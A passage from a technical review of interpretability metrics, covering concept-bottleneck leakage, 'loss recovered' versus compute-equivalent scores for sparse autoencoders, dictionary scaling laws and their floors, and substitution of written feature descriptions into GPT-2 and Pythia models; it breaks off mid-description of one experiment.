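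Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete. With 22 of the bird attributes, a bottleneck trained without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3%. Both predicted the attributes almost equally well. When he compared the five largest weights that each model used for a species, an average of 4.3 were the same, about as many as for two leak-free models with different random starts. This is fair evidence that the model with unnamed activations still uses the named attributes in much the same way. But the named attributes aren't sufficient, since the extra 25.7 percentage points of accuracy must come largely from the unnamed activations. For measuring how much capability the restriction removes, 47.6% is the better guide to what the 22 attributes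 can do on their own.

A residual channel can also be nearly sufficient and still interfere with the named concepts. Verghese and colleagues prove this with a construction, which a numerical example can illustrate. Suppose the answer is C + 10U, where the concept C and a missing factor U are independent fair coins worth 0 or 1. The network predicts C wrongly 1% of the time, and its residual channel stores only whether its prediction matches U. The final layer combines the two and always recovers U, so its average squared error is 0.01. Given the true C, the channel lacks only 0.08 of the 1 bit about U that it should supply. If a person then corrects the wrong predictions of C, the channel still refers to the old predictions, so the final layer gets U wrong in exactly those cases and the average squared error rises to 1. Verghese and colleagues found a mild version of this on the bird data,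 where correcting all 50 attributes raised the average loss by 0.02 unless they trained the model to expect corrections.

### Dividing information between concepts and a residual channel

Conditional mutual information gives a single total. Partial information decomposition splits it up. For the concepts C and a residual channel Z, it divides their joint information about the answer into four parts: the redundant part R, which either one supplies alone; the unique parts U_C and U_Z; and the synergistic part S, which is available only from both together. The parts satisfy

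I(Y;C,Z) = R + U_C + U_Z + S
I(Y;C) = R + U_C
I(Y;Z) = R + U_Z

A large R would mean that the residual channel duplicates the concepts, so the final layer could ignore the concepts, while a large U_Z would point to missing vocabulary. The information that the channel adds to the concepts, I(Y;Z|C), equals U_Z + S, so it combines missing vocabulary with a different problem, which is that correcting a concept may disturb the use of the channel if S is large. With a strict bottleneck, the decomposition is no more informative than the total. The network computes C from the full input, so when the two are compared, C has no unique information, there is no synergy, and everything missing from C is unique to the input.

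The split has four unknowns but only three equations. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that ordinary mutual information cannot determine it, and that one must add a definition of redundancy, uniqueness or synergy based on a choice of axioms. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) finds that the same inconsistencies affect a range of them. Recent applications to AI, such as *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) and *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), examine reasoning and the combination of images with text, not concept layers.

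*Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the best accuracy a concept-based classifier could reach, assuming linear relationships and Gaussian noise. The formula separates the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the interaction between them. The interaction matters because a known concept can partly stand in for a missing one that is correlated with it.

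In one illustration, a traveler knows only her distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface of the Earth, getting closer to one means getting farther from the other. If she dives into the ocean, she gets closer to both, which she can't make sense of without the concept of depth. In 50 simulations of each case, a score weighted by what matters for the task was significantly higher on a round Earth, where depth distorts the two distances, than on a flat one, where it does not. An unweighted geometric score did not distinguish the two cases. A test like this could show that a vocabulary is inadequate before anyone knows which concept is missing. However, the accuracy formula depends on linear-Gaussian assumptions, and next-token prediction is neither linear nor Gaussian.

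## Loss recovered and compute equivalents: substituting an explanation into a trained model

The identity in the previous section compares two ideal predictors, one with the concepts and one with the full input. Researchers who study large language models rarely train such a pair, because it takes less compute to replace part of a trained model's computation with an explanation and measure how much worse the model predicts. They then report the increase in loss on a scale, and the choice of scale matters a great deal. The best-known result of this kind is 98.2% on one scale and 10% on another.

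### The substitution test step by step

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token of text, called the residual stream, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform each token's vector separately. The residual stream is unrelated to the residual channel of a concept bottleneck.

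Suppose a researcher has trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 8. To test it, she runs the model on a passage up to layer 8, replaces the representation h at every token with the autoencoder's reconstruction ĥ, and runs the remaining layers as usual. These layers receive only the reconstruction, because everything the earlier layers computed reaches them through the residual stream. The excess loss is the average cross-entropy loss of the resulting predictions over a large sample of text, minus the intact model's loss on the same sample.

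A researcher could also apply the autoencoder to the output of a single attention or MLP layer. This is a milder test because the rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged.

Some researchers replace the excess loss with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact model's predictions and the substituted model's. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability assigned to the token that came next, so two models can have the same loss but assign different probabilities to every other token. The divergence also reflects those differences. It is debatable whether an explanation should reproduce them, since some of the variation in the probabilities an intact model assigns to wrong tokens is probably noise.

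A low excess loss is also easy to get with an explanation that is bad in other ways. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per token could reconstruct every vector perfectly by giving each its own feature, but would explain nothing. Reports of excess loss therefore need to include the dictionary size and the number of features active at a time.

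### Loss recovered and its baselines

To put the excess loss on a scale, researchers usually compare it with the damage from deleting the representation altogether. They record the loss after deletion, L_ablated, and compute

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_substituted) / (L_ablated − L_original)

An explanation no better than deletion scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%. If the intact model has a loss of 2 nats, and the loss rises to 13 with deletion and to 3 with substitution, the score is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. Despite this high score, substitution raises the loss from the equivalent of guessing evenly among about 7 tokens to the equivalent of guessing evenly among about 20.

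The two common ways to delete a representation are zero ablation, which replaces it with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a sample of text. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use zero ablation in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, but call it arguably too poor a baseline. An autoencoder with almost no active features still outputs a constant vector. Its score would tend to 0% under mean ablation, as it should, but under zero ablation it still gets some credit for having learned the average.

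Zero ablation of the residual stream greatly increases a model's loss because no layer received a vector of zeros during training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested it at five layers of Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The intact model had a loss of 1.97 nats, and ablation raised it to between 10.5 and 27.9 nats, depending on the layer. Guessing evenly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8 nats, so the ablated model predicted worse than a uniform guess at three of the five layers.

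Almost any working language model gets a high score against such a baseline. The first section gave losses of 2.97 nats for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and 4.54 nats for the one with 70 million. Suppose that zero ablation raises the larger model's loss to 13 nats, and that someone offers the smaller model as an explanation of the larger one. Substituting the smaller model would recover 84% of the loss, or 94% if zero ablation raised the loss to 28 nats. The smaller model would look like a nearly complete account of the larger one, despite having about a hundredth of its parameters.

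The choice of site affects the score even more than the choice of baseline. The next table uses the ablated losses that Rajamanoharan and colleagues report for layer 13 of Google's Gemma-7B, whose intact loss is 2.543 nats. The last column shows the score an explanation would get at each site if it raised the loss by the same 0.01 nats.

| Site at layer 13 | Loss after zero ablation (nats) | Loss recovered at 0.01 nats of excess loss |
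|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 30.359 | 99.96% |
| MLP output | 2.588 | 78% |
| Attention output | 2.557 | 29% |

The model predicts equally well in all three cases. The scores differ because deleting one attention output barely raises the model's loss, leaving only 0.014 nats to recover. The score also depends, though less strongly, on the layer of the residual stream. An excess loss of half a nat, which is a severe drop in capability, gives a score of 98.2% at layer 13 of Gemma-7B and 95.0% at layer 27.

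The score can also fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found autoencoders that recovered more than 100% for the attention output at layer 27 of Gemma-7B. They also found that their text differed from the text Google had trained the model on, and that mean ablation at this site lowered the loss. A model can do better with part of its computation removed when the text is unlike its training data.

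Despite these problems, loss recovered can still be used to compare autoencoders at one site in one model. L_ablated and L_original are constants there, so loss recovered is a rescaled version of the excess loss and ranks any two autoencoders in the same order. Rajamanoharan and colleagues were comparing a new autoencoder design with an older one, so the baseline did not affect which came out ahead. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses the metric this way, comparing two designs on one layer of Pythia-70M and reporting loss recovered relative to zero ablation. The problems matter when someone reads the percentage as the share of a model's capability that the explanation captures, or compares it between models. Measuring how the capability cost changes from one generation to the next requires comparing between models.

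### Errors that do more damage than their size suggests

The distance between the reconstruction and the original vector, which the autoencoder is trained to minimize, can be measured without running the model on the reconstruction. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (2024), a researcher who posts as wesg tested whether that distance predicts the harm to the model.

The experiment used publicly available autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries 32 times as wide as the representation, and 2 million tokens of text. For each representation, wesg compared the effect of substituting the autoencoder's reconstruction with the effect of substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence,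 and raised the loss 2 to 4 times as much, so the harm did not depend on distance alone. For autoencoders trained on attention outputs, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

One possible cause of the gap was that errors at many tokens reinforce each other, but the gap remained above a factor of two when wesg substituted a single token's representation. Another was shrinkage, the tendency of the sparsity penalty to make all feature values too small, but correcting for it did not remove the gap. For some tokens the reconstruction did about as much harm as a typical random vector, and for others it did far more than any of 500 random vectors.

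Readers of the post offered two explanations for why the autoencoder's error harms the model more than a random vector does. One is that the random vectors are an unfair comparison. A random vector in a space of hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it hardly disturbs the few directions that later layers use. An autoencoder that had found the right directions but got their strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its error in exactly those directions, so the ratio would not count against it. The other explanation is that the dictionary lacks some features altogether, and losing a feature harms the model more than a little noise spread over all of them. The experiment does not settle which is right. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives some support to a more complicated picture. It splits the error into a part that a linear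 function can predict and a part that it cannot. The unpredictable part appears to contain fewer unlearned features, yet it accounts for a proportional share of the excess loss. If so, larger dictionaries would recover less of that share.

Reconstruction error gives some guidance about excess loss. When OpenAI's researchers held the number of active features fixed and varied only the size of the autoencoder, excess loss followed a clean power law in the squared reconstruction error. But their own autoencoder design had lower excess loss than other designs with the same reconstruction error, so comparing explanations of different types requires running the model with each one substituted in.

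### The autoencoder that scored 98.2%

An OpenAI experiment on GPT-4, then the company's leading model, exposed the weakness of loss recovered as a metric. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's representations of 40 billion tokens. Substituting the autoencoder's reconstructions into GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation.

They put that number in a footnote. In the main text they explained that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor explanation of the model's behavior can score highly. They proposed asking instead how much training compute an ordinary language model would need to reach the same loss as the substituted one. For GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place, the answer was 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. (Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text.)

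The two figures are consistent because they compare the same excess loss with different things. The 98.2% figure means that the excess loss was 1.8% of the gap in loss between GPT-4 and a wrecked model. The 10% figure means that this excess loss was large compared with the small differences between good models. The 10% figure is more informative about how much capability an explanation misses, and it came from substitution at a single layer.

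The 10% figure, like any substitution figure, may underestimate how well a model trained with the restriction would do. An ordinary model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute could also have quite different strengths from GPT-4 with the explanation substituted in, even if both have the same loss.

### Turning excess loss into compute

The conversion uses the scaling law from the first section. Here the exponent is b and C stands for training compute:

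L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

Let C₀ be the compute of the intact model and r its reducible loss, the part that more compute could remove. Then r = a · C₀^(−b). The substituted model has an excess loss δ, so its loss above L∞ is r + δ. An ordinary model with compute C₁ reaches that loss when

a · C₁^(−b) = r + δ

Dividing this by the equation for r cancels a and gives (C₁/C₀)^(−b) = 1 + δ/r. Raising both sides to the power −1/b gives the compute-equivalent fraction:

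C₁/C₀ = (1 + δ/r)^(−1/b)

For example, if the reducible loss is 1.0 nat, the excess loss is 0.1 nats and the exponent is 0.15, the equivalent compute is 1.1^(−6.67), or about 53%, of the original. These are round numbers and do not come from any particular model. A 10% rise in the reducible loss is equivalent to losing nearly half the compute because the small exponent makes the curve shallow. On the same curve, halving the compute raises the loss by about 0.11 nats.

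With the same exponent, the 10% fraction for GPT-4 implies that 1 + δ/r = 10^0.15, or 1.41, so the substitution raised the reducible loss by 41%. If the reducible loss were 1.0 nat, the excess loss would be 0.41 nats. For that to be 1.8% of the gap to zero ablation, the gap would have to be about 23 nats, which is within the range of 10 to 28 nats for the residual stream of Gemma-7B.

The formula also shows why raw excess loss can mislead. Suppose L∞ is 1.0 nat and b is 0.15 for some family of models. An explanation that raises a weak model's loss from 4.5 to 5.0 nats makes it equivalent to a model trained with 41% of the compute. For a strong model whose loss rises from 1.5 to 2.0 nats, the figure is 1%. The excess loss is half a nat in both cases, but the strong model started with only 0.5 nats of reducible loss, compared with 3.5 for the weak one.

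The result is sensitive to each constant when the others are held fixed. In the 53% example, changing the exponent to 0.10 gives 39%, and changing it to 0.20 gives 62%. If L∞ is lower than assumed, so that r is 2.0 instead of 1.0, the result is 72%, and if r is 0.5, it is 30%. This looks like a serious weakness because nobody can observe L∞ directly.

It matters less than it seems, at least for small excess losses. When δ is small compared with r, the formula is close to

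C₁/C₀ ≈ e^(−δ/(b·r))

in which b and r appear only as a product. That product is the local slope of the curve, the rate at which loss falls as the logarithm of compute rises. A researcher who overestimates L∞, and so underestimates r, will tend to fit a larger b to the same data points, and the two errors roughly cancel. Halving r to 0.5 and doubling b to 0.30, for example, gives 54% instead of 53%. The conversion mostly needs several models whose losses lie close to that of the intact model and just above it. If the series of models reaches down as far as the substituted loss, a researcher can read the answer off the plotted points and barely needs a formula.

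### Compute-equivalent figures since 2024

Comparing models by the compute needed to reach the same loss is common outside interpretability research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) uses this comparison to measure the gain from a revised rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The compute-equivalent gain is the budget under the old rule divided by the budget that reaches the same loss under the new one. The gain was a factor of 1.75 for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 for models on the scale of Google's PaLM, so the compute equivalent of a single change can vary with model size.

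*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) applies the same inversion of a scaling law to models trained on text that contains repeats. Repetition raised the loss by only 2% to 4%, but this was equivalent to losing 19% to 33% of the compute. The paper also acknowledges that the fit is based on little data. The scaling law has three free parameters and was fitted to six training runs, about the fewest that could determine it.

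Compute-equivalent figures for explanations of trained models are still rare. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report the main ones since OpenAI's in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They write that they know of no other method, apart from OpenAI's, with such a figure. Their method splits the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training, into many simple pieces, rather than rewriting a representation as a sum of features. It then trains a second network to predict which pieces matter for a given token. The model in their experiments has four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces had any effect, and on average 205 mattered at any one token.

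Bushnaq and colleagues use a measure called pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in training when the intact model had the same loss as the reconstructed model, and report how far through training this was. The result varies considerably depending on which pieces of the reconstructed model they leave switched on.

| Pieces in use | Loss (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
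|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
| Each piece weighted by its importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

The 82.4% figure is the least relevant to how much capability is lost by using an explanation. With every piece switched on, the reconstruction nearly matches the original weights, and the small excess loss comes from a remainder that the pieces do not cover. The explanation is that about 205 pieces are enough for each token. When Bushnaq and colleagues test this by running only the pieces with importance above zero, they recover 11.8%.

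Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% favorably with OpenAI's 10%, since they replaced the weights of every layer except the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back, while OpenAI replaced one representation. This is a fair point in favor of the method, but the comparison is loose because their model, with 67 million parameters, does much less than GPT-4, so there is less for an explanation to cover. They also note that the comparison assumes both models used their compute with similar efficiency.

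Reading the fraction from a training curve also tends to overstate how good the explanation is. A model a tenth of the way through training is large for the amount of text it has seen. A smaller model trained to completion with the same compute would normally reach a lower loss, so matching the reconstruction's loss would take less compute than the training curve suggests. A fraction from a training curve is best treated as an upper estimate of the fraction from a scaling law.

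The method also does worse under a harsher version of the substitution test. Instead of giving the unimportant pieces random strengths, Bushnaq and colleagues let an optimizer choose the strengths that most disturb the model's output. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model was 0.83 after 20 optimization steps and 25.3 after 160. They argue that an explanation need not hold up under every such attack. Still, an average over random choices can hide combinations in which supposedly unimportant pieces matter a lot.

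### Objections to compute equivalents

In online discussions, interpretability researchers have debated the conversion from loss to compute equivalents. Few defend loss recovered with zero ablation as the baseline, but they disagree more about whether compute equivalents should replace it.

One complaint about compute equivalents is that they require a series of smaller models trained in the same way, whereas a researcher can compute excess loss from one model and one autoencoder. Defenders reply that the smaller models take much less compute to train than the large one, and that many published families, such as Pythia, already include them. OpenAI had its own series, with the architecture and training setup of GPT-4. The complaint is stronger when an outsider studies a model whose developer has released no smaller versions, or only versions trained differently and on different data.

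Others accept the idea but doubt that anyone can fit a scaling law precisely enough. The formula's sensitivity and the six-run fit in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* both support this doubt. The local-slope approximation partly addresses it, since small excess losses depend on a part of the curve that researchers can estimate accurately from a few well-chosen models. The approximation does not help when a substitution raises the loss above that of every model in the series, because the researcher then has to extrapolate.

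Compute equivalents may also transfer poorly between sites. Substituting a single attention output does little harm even if the explanation is poor, while substituting the residual stream does a lot. Completely removing the MLP output at layer 13 of Gemma-7B raises the loss by 0.045 nats. With the illustrative reducible loss of 1.0 and exponent of 0.15, the model without that output would still match an ordinary model trained with about 74% of the compute, so an autoencoder that explained nothing about this layer could score 74%. For the attention output, the figure would be 91%.

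Two replies weaken this objection. First, every metric based on reconstruction has the same problem, because different parts of a model hold different amounts of important information. Second, researchers can rescale a compute equivalent, as they do the loss, by reporting it alongside the figure for removing the same part completely. The researcher who raised the objection withdrew it after considering the second reply. In practice, a compute equivalent for a single MLP or attention output means little without this baseline, while the baseline for the residual stream is so low that it hardly matters.

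Most published loss-recovered scores cannot be converted to compute equivalents, because they give only the ratio of the excess loss to a gap that the reader may not know. The conversion requires the intact loss, the ablated loss and a scaling law for the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published both losses, partly so that readers could undo the normalization. With their figures, a score of 98% for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B works out to 0.34 nats of excess loss. Under the same illustrative constants as before, that would correspond to 14% of the compute, and a score of 99% to 35%, so one percentage point at the top of the scale can more than double the compute equivalent. Some critics have estimated that most autoencoders in the literature would have compute equivalents between 1% and 10%, but this is an informed guess that nobody can check without the missing numbers.

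A sparse autoencoder with a low compute equivalent may still be a useful tool. It could help someone find a particular harmful behavior, or steer a model away from it, while missing most of what the model knows. But a low compute equivalent does matter for estimating how much capability a model would lose if it had to work only through the explanation, because the parts the explanation misses are the loss being measured.

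### Substituting descriptions for features

All these figures measure what happens when a model has to run on features or pieces of weights, whether or not a person could say what the features mean. OpenAI's researchers came closer to human concepts by replacing each feature's true value with the value predicted from a written description of it.

They made the substitution at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They wrote the descriptions with Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that produces short patterns of tokens. It takes passages that activate a feature, finds the shortest run of tokens at the end of each that still produces at least half the original activation, and checks which of those tokens can be replaced by any other. A feature's description might be "the word *stop* after *don't* or *can't*". In place of the autoencoder's encoder, they used the patterns to predict which features should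 be active on each token of new text, and how strongly. They then passed the predicted values through the decoder and ran the rest of GPT-2 on the result.

This test penalizes descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. A description that matches every "stop" would activate the feature in the wrong places and disturb the model's predictions. The test also gives more weight to features that are often active, because errors in them affect more tokens.

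In the best case, GPT-2 running on predicted feature values did better than a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. This is a modest result, and replacing the autoencoder's feature values with values predicted from the descriptions lost most of what the autoencoder had captured. Larger dictionaries with fewer active features did better.

Some of that loss comes from using token patterns, which cannot express an idea such as "the writer is being sarcastic". The researchers chose them because they take little compute to run, but richer descriptions in ordinary English would probably predict the features better. The result therefore overstates how much capability GPT-2 would lose if it were restricted to human concepts at that layer. The ordinary substitution test is likely to understate the loss because it keeps features that no one has named.

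## What substitution shows as the explained model gets larger

Each substitution figure so far describes one model, so none can show whether explanations fall further behind as models improve. OpenAI's researchers ran the most direct test of this in 2024 by comparing models of several sizes. They measured how accurately sparse autoencoders rebuild a representation, which is related to lost capability but not the same.

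### Larger models need larger dictionaries

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes on the GPT-4 series of models, always with 32 active features per token. It divided the squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average representation, so 100% means the autoencoder does no better than that guess and 0% means a perfect copy.

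Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The second finding is more worrying because it means the gap between small and large models widens as the error target gets stricter. Suppose the error falls as n^(−0.20) for a small model and n^(−0.16) for a large one, where n is the number of features and both exponents are invented for illustration. Halving the error then takes a dictionary 32 times as large for the small model and 76 times as large for the large one. Cutting the error to a quarter takes a dictionary about 1,000 times as large for the small model and 5,800 times as large for the large one.

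The result is limited evidence about capability. A cap of 32 active features is probably more restrictive for a larger model, which has longer vectors and may represent more things at once. The gap might shrink if the cap rose with model size, though readers of the explanation would then have more features to examine for each token. The comparison also uses reconstruction error, which does not directly measure capability. OpenAI gives a compute-equivalent figure, 10%, only for GPT-4, so the experiment does not show whether smaller models in the series would have scored higher.

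A larger dictionary is also not a larger human vocabulary, because nobody named most of the features and some of them do nothing. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in OpenAI's autoencoders never became active, and 7% were still dead in the 16-million-feature autoencoder, which used countermeasures.

### The fitted law and its floor

OpenAI's researchers also fitted a formula for the error E as a function of the dictionary size n and the number of active features k. Rearranged slightly, it is

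E(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−g(k)) + B(k)

with

A(k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k)
g(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k
B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, at a rate set by the exponent g. The second term, B, does not depend on n, so enlarging the dictionary cannot bring the error below B. The constants describe autoencoders trained to convergence on GPT-4, and the formula has no term for the size of the explained model. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the length of the representation, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

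The next table gives the values that follow from these constants.

| Active features k | Exponent g | Growth in n that halves the error above the floor | Error at 131,072 features | Error at 1,048,576 features | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 71 times | 42% | 36% | 20% |
| 128 | 0.22 | 23 times | 34% | 28% | 18% |

More active features make the error fall faster, but quadrupling k lowers the floor by only about a tenth. The autoencoder's training compute grows by more than these growth factors, because the number of training tokens needed for convergence rose roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4 and the work per token rises about in proportion to n. Halving the error above the floor at k = 32 would therefore take roughly 1,100 times the training compute.

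Reconstruction error and excess loss fell together as the dictionary grew, so a floor in reconstruction error would probably mean a floor in excess loss. Enlarging the dictionary would then never fully close the capability gap at a fixed k. Even if the floor stayed the same in nats from one model generation to the next, the compute equivalent would still get worse.

But the floor cannot be literal, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every vector perfectly. OpenAI's researchers therefore did not expect a floor at first, and added one because the fit was much worse without it. Their tentative explanation is that representations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error from the least structured ones shrinks so slowly that it looks constant. To test this, they trained autoencoders on pure random noise with 768 dimensions, the same number as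 GPT-2 small's representations. The error fell with an exponent of 0.04 for the noise, against 0.26 for GPT-2 small. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many features at an exponent of 0.26 and about 33 million times as many at 0.04.

How much the floor matters for capability depends on what it consists of. If it were noise that the later layers ignore, a restricted model would lose nothing by dropping it. The work on the "dark matter" of autoencoders described earlier is evidence against this, because the part of the error that is hard to predict accounted for a proportional share of the excess loss. If the floor consisted of many rare concepts, restricting a model to a vocabulary of any practical size would lose knowledge. The floor could also come from the autoencoder itself, if the representation has structure that a sum of a few directions describes badly.

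### Features on curved surfaces

A sparse autoencoder treats each feature as a single direction that can be stronger or weaker. Some properties seem to have a different shape. A model might place the months of the year around a circle, for example, and no single direction describes a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied what this does to dictionary scaling. (A manifold is a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent.)

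In autoencoders trained on points on a circle, adding dictionary entries made each entry cover a shorter arc and slightly lowered the total training loss. An autoencoder that can keep lowering its loss this way may use entries to subdivide a common property instead of learning rarer ones.

Their model of this trade-off has two exponents. The properties in the data become rarer down the list, with the i-th most common one appearing with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+α)). The loss on a property that has m entries falls as m^(−β). The autoencoder shares out its N entries so as to minimize the total loss, which gives two regimes:

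- If β is greater than α, the number of properties found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the share of entries that find something new tends to zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many properties. In one simulation, only the most common property was curved and all the others were simple. When β was much smaller than α, an autoencoder with 100 million entries found 3 million properties and used the other 97 million entries on the curved one. A person naming these entries would find 3 million concepts and about 97 million near-duplicates.

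Total loss in this regime falls as N^(−β). With β = 0.05, a dictionary a thousand times as large would reduce it by only 29%, so the decline would be hard to tell from a floor.

It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. They measured β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. But when they let the strength of the property vary as well as its position, which they consider more realistic, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from more entries after about two per dimension. They also found few crowded entries in public autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2. Their rough estimates of α range from 0.07 to 0.7. They did not vary the size of the explained model, so their work offers a possible mechanism for OpenAI's finding about larger models but does not test it.

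### Geometry layer by layer

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested a related idea on real models. OpenAI had fitted its law at one layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues used 844 public autoencoders to fit a version of it at every layer of two Gemma 2 models, one with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers and the other with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. They also estimated several properties of the cloud of representations at each layer. The two most important were its curvature and its intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying in the cloud.

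They first fitted the law without a floor, because most layers had autoencoders in only two sizes. The exponent varied a lot between layers, and curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation in the smaller model and 93% in the larger one. Because curvature varies with depth in the network, they also held out blocks of neighboring layers and predicted the exponents of those layers from the rest. Dimension and curvature together accounted for 83% of the variation in the smaller model and 96% in the larger one. No formula based on depth alone accounted for more than 18%.

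The floor explains much of this pattern. At three layers of the smaller model that had more autoencoder sizes, the exponent seemed to fall from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose. Once Zaher and colleagues allowed for a floor, the exponent stayed between 0.38 and 0.40, and the floor rose instead. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes could have the same problem, because a higher floor and a slower decline look alike over a limited range of dictionary sizes.

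One experiment separated the effects of dimension and curvature by training autoencoders with 32 active features on each of 150 artificial surfaces. Dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained with the largest dictionary, and dimension explained 23%. The autoencoders rebuilt perfectly flat surfaces almost exactly.

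The proposed explanation is that a sum of k directions spans a flat region, and a curved surface bends away from any flat region that touches it. To cover the bend, the autoencoder needs enough active features for the surface's d dimensions and for the directions in which it bends, of which there can be up to d(d+1)/2. The layers with fitted floors had an estimated dimension of about 15 to 26, so full coverage could take between 135 and 377 active features per token, whereas the figures above are for 50. If this explanation is right, part of the floor comes from approximating a curved surface with a small number of straight directions, and a better method could remove that part without any new concepts.

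The evidence for the floor is weaker than the evidence for the exponents. It comes from six layers, and Zaher and colleagues claim only that extra dictionary width reduces the remaining error slowly over the sizes trained so far. The largest autoencoders were also undertrained. By OpenAI's rule for convergence, those with a million features needed about 60 billion tokens but got 16 billion, which would make their errors too high and could exaggerate a floor.

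The study covers two model sizes but does not test the effect of size. Zaher and colleagues fitted each model separately, and the two sets of autoencoders have different dictionary sizes. They did find that a rule fitted on either model predicted the other's exponents almost as well as a rule fitted on the other model directly. If this holds more widely, a larger model is harder to explain only to the extent that its representations have more dimensions or more curvature. Measuring those two properties across a family of models would test this with fairly little compute, since it needs no autoencoders.

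Comparisons between unrelated models cannot replace such a test. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports reconstruction scores for autoencoders on five language models, and the lowest belong to Llama-3-8B and the later layers of Qwen3-8B. Each model has its own autoencoders, so a low score could come from the model or from its autoencoder. The score is also the share of a vector's squared length that the reconstruction recovers, with no average vector subtracted first. A reconstruction that was only the average vector could therefore score well on a model whose representations all point in roughly the same direction.

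### From features to words

An autoencoder's features still need descriptions before people can use them as concepts, and the descriptions lose something too. Suppose a researcher runs a model three times: intact, with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and with feature values predicted from written descriptions. The total excess loss is then

L_words − L_intact = (L_features − L_intact) + (L_words − L_features)

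The first bracket is the reconstruction loss and the second is the loss from putting the features into words. Their sum is the loss from restricting a finished model to a human vocabulary, for a given dictionary and way of writing descriptions.

In OpenAI's version of this test on GPT-2 small, described in the previous section, the quality of the descriptions varied widely. One token pattern's predictions that its feature was active were correct 97% of the time, and they covered 56% of the cases where it was active. For another feature's pattern, the figures were 6% and 5%.

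Informal evidence also suggests that this step gets harder in larger models. OpenAI's researchers tended to find more complex features in GPT-4 than in GPT-2, such as features for one idea across several languages or for algebraic rings. They also reported that many randomly sampled activations of GPT-4's features did not fit a single clear meaning. They did not repeat the substitution of descriptions on GPT-4, so the loss from this step has not been measured at two model sizes.

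Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, used ordinary English descriptions to explain part of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. They replaced the MLP in its sixth layer with a transcoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from passages that activated it. Then Llama 3 8B read each description along with new text and rated from zero to ten how strongly the feature should be active on the last token. Paulo and Belrose replaced the transcoder's own feature values with these predictions and ran the rest of Pythia as usual.

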